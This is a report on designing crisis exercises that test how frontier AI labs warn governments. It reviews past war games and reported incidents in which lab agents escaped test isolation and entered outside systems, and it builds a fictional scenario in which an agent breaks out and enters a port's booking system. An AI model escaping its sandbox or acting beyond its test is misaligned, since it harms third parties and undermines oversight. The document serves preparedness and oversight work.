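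The players' sense of how much time they had depended partly on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured faster and more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedure. Two officials could therefore read the same message from a lab and disagree about whether to wake the president. The lab would do better to leave out the term "AGI" and describe what the model did, under what conditions and with how much human help.

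An organiser could replay the second turn with real testers. A lab's player would send the claim to CAISI, whose staff would examine an invented set of test results and brief the officials making the decision. Evaluators could then check whether the testers' doubts reach those officials. A finding that "the model passed most of our tests, but the company chose the tasks" can easily be shortened to "the model passed" by the time it reaches a cabinet secretary.

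In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another report titled *Infinite Potential*, summarise ten exercises on this scenario with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

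They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Officials would need different information from a lab for each policy. To decide on restrictions, they must know what a model can do, which the lab's tests may show. To find dangerous users, they need to know who asked the model for what, and the lab's lawyers will probably treat that as confidential customer data. A lab could share test results quickly but release names very slowly, so an exercise that tests only one would give a misleading picture of the other.

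Disease surveillance also begins only when people are already ill. An AI lab might have noticed a suspicious series of questions weeks earlier, though such questions can look much like ordinary research. Health officials would need to know such evidence exists before they could ask for it.

### Three European cabinets and a state-backed model

European officials faced the same dependence on companies in a scenario where the government had an interest in the company's success. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, held three sessions, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each session. This makes the sessions better evidence of how governments think than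 the Robot Insurgency runs with few officials, although there were only three sessions and the officials were playing their ministers' jobs instead of their own.

In the scenario, criminals use a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has funded and publicly backed the model's developer. In the second turn, a competing model appears with equivalent capabilities and few safeguards. It is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it.

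The officials debated whether they were facing a national crisis or a more routine operational problem, and concluded that governments should agree on escalation thresholds beforehand. This is sensible, but such thresholds are hard to write because a lab and an agency count different things. Suppose the lab sees 400 accounts using its model to write attack code, up from 50 a week earlier, while the national cyber agency knows of nine hospitals that have lost access to their records. A threshold of 20 hospitals would not help the lab's staff decide whether to call the agency. A useful threshold would also cover what the lab can see and specify who compares the two counts.

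The officials could not reliably assess the model's risks themselves, so they depended on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased assessment. The state's investment made this worse because it gave ministers their own reasons to believe good news. To act against the developer, a strategic asset, they had to admit a failure of governance and accept political and economic damage.

Similar conflicts could arise in any country that funds a lab, and an organiser could build one into a test. The lab would send its first warning to the ministry that pays for the model, and evaluators would record when the national cyber agency hears of it and whether the wording has become milder. This would test communication across a division within the government that the lab's staff may not know exists.

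Participants also asked for structured information flows between developers and governments, because in the crisis they knew only what the developer chose to share. They suggested using public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain more information. That might work with a company that depends on state contracts, but the second turn removes this leverage. The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot see who is running a copy or withdraw it, so even a cooperative developer could tell officials little about the attacks. Evidence would have to come from the victims, the companies that rent out computing power, and the security firms investigating the intrusions. A playbook that begins with calling the developer needs an alternative for open-weight models.

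The officials also found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so the agencies could not decide whom to help first. A prompt and accurate report from the lab would not have solved this. The officials thought specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad public warning, but agencies can send it only if they know which organisations those are.

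### Exercises with a lab in the story

A simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025 began with a possible loss of control at a frontier lab. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) says players received ambiguous intelligence about the lab, followed by signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI. They played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers including China.

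The institute's account names no one in the role of the lab, although the lab's staff would know most about what had happened. A real official with doubtful intelligence about a US company would probably call the company early on, even though its managers might be confused themselves or play the problem down. An exercise that included a lab would show whether officials know whom to call and how much they are willing to reveal about how they learned of the problem. If the tip came from a secret source, they may not be allowed to ask a precise question.

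One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such contingencies. That was one person's impression in April 2025, before California's reporting law and most of the newer US channels existed. An organiser could now include the law and these channels in an exercise and see whether the players use them.

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Microsoft and Baidu, as they compete to build far more powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. These games took place before the RAND, European and Washington sessions described above, but they include a conflict of interest that most of those sessions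 leave out.

Players who ran companies generally stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority inside the firm. Even when teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, deception was common and trust was hard to establish. Governments tended to react slowly and were usually still responding to the effects of the previous generation of technology. Theft of models or technical secrets was among the most common events in all the games.

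These findings are weak evidence about how real labs behave. They come from structured interviews in which an independent specialist asked the game's three lead facilitators what they remembered, and the published list of patterns doesn't include how often each one occurred. The game is also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and it deliberately creates a race in which players compete for researchers and computing power, which gives them a reason to hide their problems.

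The design is still useful for testing an information-sharing channel. In a cooperative tabletop exercise, the lab's player loses nothing by being frank. If that player knows a rival will release a model on Friday and reporting a flaw might delay the lab's own release by a month, the decision becomes much more realistic. The agency's player could also have a competing interest, such as not embarrassing a minister who has just praised the company.

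*AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a broader discussion, a full-day exercise held in Canada in spring 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. The participants came from government, academia and business. Including people from companies is valuable because they can immediately correct an official's mistaken idea of what companies know. In a real crisis, though, they would be in a different building, and probably in a different country if the model came from a US lab.

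### What the labs rehearse

The labs hold exercises of their own, but little is public about them. In October 2026, Curi reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, power or water. The planning reportedly focused on educating members of Congress, because the executives wanted to influence the laws that would follow. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios to prepare, but don't regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

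The labs' security teams may also hold technical exercises that nobody described to a reporter, and OpenAI's statement is broad enough to include them. But a rehearsal of the political fallout starts when the public already knows what happened. In the hypothetical water plant case, that would be long after the lawyer's hour and the unanswered email.

The political rehearsals could still affect the channel, because some of the same executives may have to approve the first warning. After imagining hostile hearings in Congress, an executive might decide that early disclosure is the best defence, or might want to wait until the company is sure of its facts. Organisers would not learn which choice the executive would make from an exercise that uses a stand-in, so a lab's board could reasonably ask for the real decision-maker to take part.

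RAND researchers Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on published research, interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises for *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*. They suggest that frontier developers maintain both a distinct function for AI risks and formal escalation routes, which are rules for passing a concern up to someone who can decide. A lab can test an escalation route on its own with a drill, by giving a junior engineer an invented finding and timing how long it takes to reach the decision-maker.

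One lab cannot rehearse other parts of a crisis alone. Curi describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, an attacker used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The attacker also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help find places to sell the data. Anthropic's records might therefore have shown only the attempted sale, while the banks could see the break-in but probably not the search for a buyer. An exercise based on this case would give each organisation only the evidence it would have had, to test who first connects the break-in to the sale.

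### From officials' questions to a test of the channel

In Robot Insurgency and the three European sessions, every player was on the government side. Players in Two Moonshots also advised the president, and they received the company's message through a briefing. These exercises could therefore show what officials would want to know, but they did not include any exchange of messages between a lab and an agency, so they don't show whether a lab would have noticed the problem, agreed to report it or found the right office.

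RAND includes companies in some of its sessions. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with participants from government, business and civil society. Those games concern economic and social disruption, such as AI displacing workers faster than existing safety nets can cope. Business leaders have much to contribute on that subject, but it does little to test a channel for urgent warnings. RAND's older *Strategic Information Warfare* drew on exercises closer to what a lab exercise needs, in which senior national security officials worked through a crisis alongside representatives of the telecommunications and information systems industries. Those exercises used the "Day After" method, from which RAND developed its AGI sessions, so there is no obvious reason why the method could not include labs.

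RAND's researchers have a good answer to the complaint that their games leave the channel untested. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful for exploring a problem when people do not yet know which factors matter or how they relate. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. Planners need to know what information a channel must carry before they can sensibly test it, and they can start finding out in two hours with a dozen people. Robot Insurgency was not designed to test the channel, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not doing so. But a government would be wrong to hold such a session and then announce that its arrangements with the labs had passed a test.

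In exploratory exercises without the labs, however, players can ask for any capability without learning whether it is possible. An official may want to know within an hour who controls an AI agent, while the lab can say only that the account holder paid with a stolen card and connected through three countries. A lab engineer in the room can work out with the official what a realistic first answer would contain. CNAS recommended in November 2025 that officials, companies and nonprofits hold regular tabletop exercises together to strengthen the connections between the people who would respond.

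The officials' questions can serve as a first specification for an information-sharing channel. For each question, an organiser needs to find out who might have the answer and then test whether it reaches the officials.

| What officials wanted to know | Who might have the answer | What a test could record |
|---|---|---|
| Whose AI agents are these? | Each lab, including those whose models are not involved | When the last lab has answered yes or no |
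| Was it an accident or an attack? | The lab, if the agents escaped from its own tests, or otherwise perhaps the company that hosted them | Whether officials can tell an early guess from a confirmed finding |
| Which machines should we disconnect? | Manufacturers and network operators | Whether the agency can find and reach them |
| Is the company's claim about its model true? | The lab and independent testers | Whether the testers' doubts reach the people who decide |
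| Is this a national crisis? | Nobody alone, since the lab sees misuse and the agency sees victims | Who compares the two, and when |

Repeated games can also suggest how quickly the answers must arrive. Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs of Robot Insurgency may be able to analyse and attribute the attack rapidly. An organiser could also vary when players receive a lab's finding, giving it to one group at the start, to another a day later in the scenario, and to a third not at all. If the groups without the finding order military forces to move on the second day, the channel has to deliver it on the first. With so few groups, a difference could be due to the particular players, so the result would be a rough deadline.

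A functional exercise can then test whether the channel meets that deadline. Suppose the committee needs an answer within 24 hours. The lab takes ten hours to analyse its logs and six to approve the message, the agency takes five to check it, and officials take four to prepare the briefing. The answer arrives an hour late, although each team may think it worked quickly. If the lab cuts its approval time to two hours, the answer arrives three hours early.

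A test of the channel should also cover the committee's own questions. In Robot Insurgency, players could ask the expert in the room and get an answer within moments. In the test, a question such as "could these agents be copies of your model?" should go from the committee to the agency and then to the lab's duty engineer, and the answer should return by the same route. The evaluators should start timing when the official asks the question, because someone may first have to find out who is allowed to call the lab.

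## Writing the exercise: players, ground rules, scenario and injects

The questions that officials asked in RAND's games can become test objectives if an observer can tell whether and when the officials got answers. One such objective is "Does the duty officer at the agency learn of the breach before the lab's public statement?" Two evaluators working separately would reach the same answer, and both could record when the officer learned of the breach. "Improve coordination between labs and government" is a worse objective because an evaluator wouldn't know what to look for.

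FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* calls for a reasonable number of objectives, each specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In an exercise that tests communication channels, an objective should also say who must learn what, without specifying how the information reaches them. A duty officer who hears the news from a foreign colleague has still heard it, though the detour is worth recording. Planners also need to define "learn". An unopened email does not count, and the officer should be able to explain what happened and what needs to be done.

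The Medicare breach shows that several separate delays can make a single warning late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Its timeline shows that OpenAI found the intrusion late and then waited to report it, and the government then lost more time. The dates that first became public did not show whether OpenAI had been slow to find the intrusion or slow to report it.

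| What happened (Australian dates, 2026) | Time taken | Objective that would test for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent entered the portal on 19 June, and the company's security team had documented it by 12 August | Up to 54 days | How soon after an agent leaves its test does someone at the lab know? |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days more | Does a first notice go out before the lab finishes its investigation? |
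| Staff saw the email on 11 September | Almost 36 hours | When does a person read the notice? |
| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach | Nine days after the email | When do the officials who must decide or explain find out? |
| Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September | 12 days after the email | When does the recipient put its first question to the lab? |

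The date of that first question comes from the Guardian's reporting, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing, so the agency could have asked much sooner. According to the same summary, the company wanted to give agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier.

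### Choosing the players

OpenAI sent its notice at 2:42 a.m. to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's cyber operations centre works around the clock, but staff checked this mailbox only once a day. In a tabletop exercise, the person who does the daily check would have been a more useful player than the head of the centre, who could truthfully have said that somebody is always on duty.

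An organiser should invite everyone who would handle the message. At a lab, that probably means the engineer who reads the test logs, the night security lead, the duty lawyer and the head of communications. At an agency, it means whoever opens the mail, the analyst who judges how serious the message is, and the official who may telephone another government.

Communications staff belong in the exercise, though they are easy to forget because they do not investigate anything. A badly timed announcement can undo everyone else's work, for example if a press officer publishes at nine without knowing that a foreign agency will get its warning at ten. Information Age found that government staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

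Executives should be on call because some decisions need them, but a meeting between leaders is an unreliable way to pass on a warning. According to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny, Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known about it. An exercise for executives alone would miss that possibility, because the facilitator would have told them about the simulated breach.

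FEMA recommends an "extent of play agreement", in which each organisation states in writing how far it will take part. For a channel exercise, the agreement should list the hours, the posts and the number of people normally on duty in each post. Those staffing numbers would have made Cyber Storm IX easier to interpret.

People who plan the exercise should not play in it. FEMA allows the two roles to overlap when staff are short, as long as planners do not reveal sensitive details. But in a test of detection, even a discreet planner who knows which line of a log matters will find it at once. A small lab may have to assign its second-best log analyst to the planning team so that its best can play without knowing the scenario.

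### Regulators and open investigations

Some of the labs that most need to practise are under investigation or in court. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi first reported that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

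The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January over agents that broke out of tests and hacked other organisations, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In October it asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. With a working information-sharing channel, it would have learned that within days of each breach.

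Anthropic is also in dispute with the Pentagon. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

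There is a good case for inviting regulators anyway. In a real crisis, they would be waiting for a report, and the lab's lawyer would be thinking about them. Leaving them out of the exercise removes much of the pressure that delays warnings. Regulators' own mailboxes and duty officers also need testing as much as anyone's. British banks took part in the Waking Shark II exercise alongside their supervisors.

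The banks, however, were practising for attacks by outsiders. In the AI cases, the lab's own system caused the damage, so a frank account of what went wrong is closer to an admission of fault. FEMA wants facilitators to remind players that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment", but that reminder does not bind the FTC. A lab's lawyers would probably assume that notes from an exercise on escaped agents could become evidence about its safeguards, and would tell staff to say little. The exercise would then measure how cautious staff are when they know investigators are listening.

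In the United States, the exercise loses little by leaving out the FTC, because none of the main warning channels runs through it. The EU's AI Office is harder to leave out, since it receives reports of serious incidents and also enforces the AI Act. It could send staff who receive reports, with a written statement of what they may pass on to colleagues in enforcement. If the lawyers cannot agree on that statement, a member of the control group should play the office, and the after-action report should disclose the substitution.

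The Pentagon is hard to leave out for a different reason. The NSA is part of the same department and has a central role in the early-access framework, so Anthropic cannot rehearse that channel without involving part of the organisation it is fighting in court. The dispute may also affect what the company is willing to demonstrate. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the judges in the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Withdrawing a model within ten minutes during an exercise would please crisis planners, but the government's lawyers might cite it as an example of that influence.

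Organisers can measure some of the effect that an investigator's involvement has on candour. Before play, each lab's lawyer privately drafts two versions of the first notice, one for a cyber agency alone and one for an agency that will copy it to an investigator. The lawyer tells the evaluators only which kinds of fact the second version leaves out. If it leaves out the time of discovery, the prospect of an investigation is already reducing what the lab tells the agency.

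### Ground rules

The most important rule is that nobody should mistake the exercise for a real emergency. FEMA wants documents and messages clearly marked, and an exercise that tests a channel should mark every email, file and phone call. The word EXERCISE should appear in the subject line and in the first and last lines of the text, because people often forward only part of a message. Messages to foreign recipients should also include the word in the recipient's language. Players need an agreed phrase, such as "real world", to signal a real emergency that interrupts play. The control group also needs a way to stop the exercise within minutes.

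Marking messages with the word EXERCISE can make the measured response times a little less realistic. A clerk who sees the word may open the email faster than usual because the boss is watching, or may leave it until the real work is done. This is still much better than a real port or hospital shutting down its computers because of an invented warning.

A non-attribution rule lets participants use what they learn but not reveal who said it. Because there are so few labs, planners should also agree in advance which findings go only to the organisation concerned. Another rule should bar players from asking each other whether anything like the scenario has really happened. If the exercise uncovers a real flaw or an unreported incident, the people responsible should handle it outside the exercise under the normal rules, since ground rules cannot override a legal duty to report.

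Traffic Light Protocol labels can cause confusion in an exercise because they appear on both the real exercise documents and the invented messages that players label as part of the test. For example, the pages of CISA's (2024) ready-made tabletop manual for the information technology sector carry labels meant for its real readers. If a player marks an invented warning red, an evaluator should still be able to discuss it in the hotwash. The simplest solution is to put the real label in the header beside the word EXERCISE and leave the player's label in the text.

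FEMA recommends similar separation when an exercise uses both classified and unclassified material, with separate control groups and barriers between them. Many lab employees have no security clearance, and a foreign government may not be entitled to see the material either. Organisers can avoid most of the difficulty by inventing a secret, treating it as classified during play and keeping everything on ordinary systems. This tests whether officials know how to obtain a version they can share, but checking that the secure telephone works still needs a short drill among people with clearances.

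Competition law becomes relevant as soon as two labs are in the same room. They should have a written agenda and a lawyer present, and should not discuss prices, customers or release dates. A legal risk may arise when someone sensibly suggests that both labs stop testing agents until a fault is fixed, because rivals who agree to hold back their work may face legal trouble even when their motive is safety. The 2015 Act's antitrust protection probably would not cover such an agreement, which goes beyond sharing information. The facilitator should ask each lab separately whether it would stop testing, and let each decide alone.

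Officials cannot promise that their notes will stay private. A senator asked for the Australian messages, and they became public about two months after officials wrote them. In the United States, people can request federal agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts some confidential business information. States have their own laws. Before the exercise, lawyers should agree on who will keep which records and which ones each agency may have to release. Labs can then keep their most sensitive working notes themselves. Officials should not move discussions to private messaging apps to avoid the law, because they would have to keep records in a real incident too.

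### A worked example: the agent and the port

Planners write the scenario after setting the objectives and choosing the players, but they also need to know how information normally moves. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume V* (2005), a guide to exercises on preventing attacks, lists an analysis of the information-sharing environment before its tools for building a scenario.

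The example is a functional exercise. Alder and Birch are fictional frontier labs in the same country, and Norland is a fictional country nine hours ahead. The other players are a new clearinghouse for software flaws, a national cyber agency and a government body that tests AI models. A US organiser could use Gold Eagle, CISA and CAISI in these three roles.

On Monday night, Alder tests an unreleased AI agent by asking it to plan cargo routes. The software that should keep the test off the internet has a fault, so the agent reaches the internet and enters the booking system of a state-owned port in Norland, where it reads some settings and leaves one small file. It takes no personal data and stops when the test ends five hours later, but nobody at Alder notices the intrusion until Thursday.

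On Friday at 18:00 Norland time, the port opens bookings for the following week. If its manager hears by 16:30 that the system may be unsafe, staff can switch to paper. If the warning comes later, ships will rely on bookings in a system that an intruder has entered. Nobody is likely to die, but the delay could be expensive.

The plot resembles the Hugging Face breach and a similar case at Anthropic, whose Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc. Planners should not copy either case exactly while investigations are open, because a player's criticism of the fictional lab could look like a comment on a real one. Using a port in the scenario makes this confusion less likely because it differs enough from those cases.

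FEMA calls the fixed facts of a scenario the "ground truth" and lists all participants as recipients of the document that contains these facts. In a channel exercise, only the control group and evaluators should have that document, because each player starts with a different part of the scenario.

| Player | What it knows at the start | What it needs from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | It ran a test on Monday | How soon Norland needs a warning |
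| Birch | It will start its own test with the same isolation software at 22:00 on Thursday | That the software has a fault |
| Clearinghouse | Nothing unusual | Which product has the fault, and who uses it |
| Cyber agency | Its usual contacts in Norland | What the agent did |
| Testing body | How Alder's previous model behaved | Whether the new agent has stopped |
| Norland | The port's booking deadline | That an agent entered the system, and when |

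The organisers want to answer five questions:

1. Does Norland's duty officer know by 16:30 on Friday, Norland time, that Alder's agent entered the port's system?
2. Does Norland know before Alder makes a public statement?
3. Does Birch learn of the fault before it starts its test?
4. Does the cyber agency give Norland a useful warning without revealing a secret source?
5. Does everyone who receives a false report also receive the correction?

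### The injects

Play runs from 15:00 on Thursday to 07:30 on Friday at Alder, which is midnight to 16:30 on Friday in Norland. Each inject tests one or more of the eight steps from detection to action.

| No. | Time at Alder (in Norland) | Recipient | Content | Expected onward message | Step tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thu 15:00 (Fri 00:00) | Alder's test engineer | A routine 12-page log of Monday's test, with unexpected outside connections on page 9 | The engineer tells the security lead that the test was not sealed | Detect |
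| 2 | Thu 16:00 (Fri 01:00) | Alder's security lead | One connection led to a port's booking system in Norland, with no sign of damage | The lead tells the duty lawyer that someone outside Alder needs to know | Recognise as reportable |
| 3 | Thu 17:00 (Fri 02:00) | Alder's duty lawyer | The executive who approves outside notices is on a flight until midnight | The lawyer gets a decision from a deputy | Authorise |
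| 4 | Thu 18:00 (Fri 03:00) | Alder's head of communications | A reporter has heard that an agent "got out" and will publish at 21:00 | The head asks the security lead who must hear first | Choose the recipient |
| 5 | Thu 19:00 (Fri 04:00) | Whoever is trying to reach Norland | The secure message service rejects the notice | The sender tries another route and confirms that a person has the notice | Send |
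| 6 | Thu 20:00 (Fri 05:00) | Clearinghouse's duty officer | A software company reports a fault in the isolation software under its old product name | The officer connects this with Alder's report and warns Birch, which postpones its test | Interpret and act |
| 7 | Thu 23:00 (Fri 08:00) | Norland's duty officer | The port complains that its booking system is slow and blames a contractor | The officer finds Alder's notice among the night's messages and calls Alder | Receive |
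| 8 | Fri 00:30 (Fri 09:30) | Alder's two on-call engineers | The cyber agency wants the logs, and the testing body wants to know whether the agent has stopped, both within an hour | The security lead tells both which answer will come first | Send |
| 9 | Fri 02:00 (Fri 11:00) | Cyber agency's duty officer | A secret report that a foreign intelligence service has also probed the port's system | The officer gets permission to send Norland a version without the source | Authorise |
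| 10 | Fri 03:30 (Fri 12:30) | Testing body's duty scientist | An anonymous post claims that a copy of the agent is running in a Norland hospital | The scientist asks Alder to check, and tells others only that the claim is unconfirmed | Interpret |

The control group's own list needs every field that FEMA recommends, including the means of delivery, the type of inject and space for notes. The injects leave out how the agent got through the isolation software and into the port. Players need to know that a fault exists, which product has it and how sure Alder is, but instructions for exploiting it would add nothing to the test and could cause harm if the document leaked.

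The expected messages are predictions, and an unexpected message may work better. For example, Alder could call Norland directly or ask its own cyber agency to do so, and either would serve the objective if the warning arrived. If players do something earlier than listed, FEMA advises noting the time and letting play continue.

The control group also has to decide what to do if a message never comes. If the engineer has not noticed page 9 by 15:45, a controller playing a colleague can ask about it, and the evaluator records that detection failed. At inject 7, nobody should step in, even if Alder has told Norland nothing. Norland's officer then has only a complaint about a slow computer, as in reality.

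### Devices that expose failures

This design relies mainly on giving the two sides different information. Alder knows about the agent and Norland knows about the deadline, but neither knows both. Alder might therefore send an accurate notice marked "for attention next week", and the urgency will emerge only if someone asks the other side how soon it needs to act. Seating the players together at lunch can spoil the test, because they may share what they know outside the exercise.

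Planners should choose the person the playbook relies on most to be absent. In inject 3, that is the executive who approves outside notices. The playbook may name a deputy, but the deputy may not know they have been named or may be unwilling to decide alone. The executive has to stay unreachable, because many executives will answer a text if they hear that their team is struggling.

A channel can fail visibly or silently. The service in inject 5 returns an error, so the sender knows that something is wrong. In a harder version, the service accepts the notice but never delivers it, and only a sender who asks for confirmation will find out. OpenAI's unread email to Services Australia was a similar silent failure.

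A false report is useful only if the players can disprove it. Alder can check the claim about the hospital against its records and find that the agent stopped on Monday night. Passing on the correction is a more revealing test. If the scientist told the cyber agency and the agency told Norland, the correction has to reach all of them, and people are often less eager to forward a correction than an alarm.

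In inject 8, the same small team of engineers gets two requests. This is realistic because few people at a lab may understand a new model well enough to answer, and several agencies will want their help at once. Each agency may think its own request is small. Without a rule about priority, the engineers will probably answer whoever calls most often, which may not help the port.

Real lawyers need to check the scenario's legal barriers before play. If the planners invent a rule, players may remember it and hold back information in a real crisis. The secret report in inject 9 can test whether officials know how to share the useful part, such as advice not to assume that Alder's agent was the only intruder. In another version, Alder's logs could contain a customer's personal data, and the lawyer would have to decide what to remove before sending them.

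A first run should probably leave out injects 8 and 10. If Norland gets its warning late after an absence, a broken channel, a rumour and a dispute over two engineers, nobody will know which contributed most to the delay. Organisers can add the two injects in a later run, once they have seen how the channel works with fewer problems.

### How a scenario goes wrong

The most common temptation is to make the scenario too catastrophic. Suppose Alder's agent took over the port's cranes and killed a worker. The security lead would immediately see the need to tell people outside Alder, and the duty lawyer would approve the notice in minutes. The exercise would skip the steps where a report of a modest but worrying event is most likely to stall. A disaster scenario can test whether an agency can handle 500 calls in an hour, but it is a poor test of how people decide whether a borderline event is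 serious enough to report.

A scenario can also be too tidy, as CISA's was when the facilitator revealed the poisoned filter. A tidy version of the port scenario would give the engineer a single alarming line, send every fact to the right person and make every fact true. The worked example instead hides the connections on page 9, uses an old product name and has the port blame the wrong cause. Planners should add a few routine messages unrelated to the plot, because a player who receives only three messages all evening will treat each one as a clue.

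The wording of a scenario can give away the answer. If an inject begins "a reportable incident has occurred", the lawyers no longer have to decide whether the incident is reportable. The exercise's name and participant list can also reveal too much. An engineer invited to "Exercise Runaway Agent" knows what to look for, and a lab that sees Norland on the list knows whom to call. A neutral name and separate briefings for each organisation help prevent this. FEMA recommends briefing players, controllers and observers separately to spare them irrelevant material, and here separate briefings also keep the plot secret.

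Before the exercise, the planners can give the first three injects to a few colleagues who know nothing about it and ask each what they would do next. If all of them immediately write "call Norland", the scenario is too easy. If none can see why the log might matter, the engineer will probably miss it too. The planners then need to decide whether they want that finding or have made the clue unfairly hard to spot.

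## Recording and measuring what happens to information

After the port exercise, players may well disagree about what happened. Alder's security lead remembers warning Norland "straight away", while Norland's duty officer remembers a vague email on the second day. To find out who is right, evaluators need a log of every message, a chart of who held each important fact and when, and short tests of what players believed at the time.

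The results in this section come from an invented four-day version of the exercise, because 16 hours is too short to capture some of the slowest decisions. Staff work their normal shifts. Alder's engineer notices the agent's outside connections at 09:00 on Monday, 48 hours after the agent entered the port's booking system. The port opens its bookings 24 hours later, and after that, switching to paper no longer prevents the harm.

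### The message log

Computers can do much of the logging. In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2016) studied a two-week exercise by American and British military staff. The network automatically recorded the sender, recipient and time of 19,168 emails among 213 people, along with 3,191 telephone calls.

That log didn't include the text of the emails. In the second week, staff who wrote to more colleagues tended to know less about the situation. Without the text, the researchers couldn't tell whether writing had distracted these people or they wrote because they needed information.

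Evaluators of a lab's channel should therefore keep the text as well. Each log entry needs the sender, the intended and actual recipients, the means of sending, the critical facts in the message and any limits on sharing it. It also needs the times when the message was sent, when a person opened it and when that person first acted on it. A mail server would have recorded OpenAI's notice to Services Australia as delivered long before anyone at the agency read it. Alder and Norland are nine hours apart, so the log should use one time zone.

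Telephone calls and corridor conversations need a human observer, who can be inconspicuous. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports on 73 drills in which actors went to hospitals and clinics with invented symptoms of bird flu. The actors entered the times on their phones as they went along. The person making the test call in an unannounced test of a channel could do the same.

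### Who held each fact, and what people believed

Before play, the planners list the critical facts. For each one, they write down who starts with it, who needs it and what that person should do with it. The evaluators then make a chart with a row for each fact and a column for each player, and enter the time each player first had each fact.

Researchers have long used a similar design to study teamwork. The International C2 Institute's *Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust* is a software platform that gives each participant some of the facts about a future terrorist attack. Nobody gets enough facts to work out the answer alone, so participants have to share them to succeed.

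Belief checks test whether players have understood the facts they hold. In the military exercise, play stopped twice a day while staff answered a questionnaire on their screens. It averaged about eight questions, such as how long ago the last medical evacuation had taken place. According to Buchler and colleagues, the correct answers came from events in the simulation and from the experts who controlled the scenario.

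Here is an invented check from the port exercise, at 20:00 on Monday.

| Question | Control group's truth | Alder's security lead | Cyber agency's duty officer | Norland's duty officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what caused the latest problem you are dealing with? | Alder's agent | Alder's agent | A foreign intelligence service | A careless contractor |
| Is it still going on? | No | No | Yes | Don't know |
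| When is the next deadline that matters? | 09:00 on Tuesday | End of the week | Don't know | 09:00 on Tuesday |

Alder and Norland together have every answer right, so the problem is in how information passes between them. If all three players had been wrong about the cause, the evaluators would look first at detection.

The questions must not tell players anything they don't already know. Asking "Has Alder told you about its agent?" would itself warn them. The correct answers also change during play, so the control group should record them at the time of each check. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* includes a "ground truth advisor", who keeps the scenario's details consistent and would be well suited to recording the answers.

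In the military exercise, an unanswered question counted as a wrong answer. When testing an information-sharing channel, it is better to count "don't know" separately, because an officer who knows that something is missing may call and ask, but one who is wrongly sure that a contractor is to blame probably won't.

Evaluators should then compare each wrong answer with the log. If Norland's officer had already opened a message that named Alder's agent, either the message was unclear or the officer misread it. If no such message had arrived, the fault came earlier.

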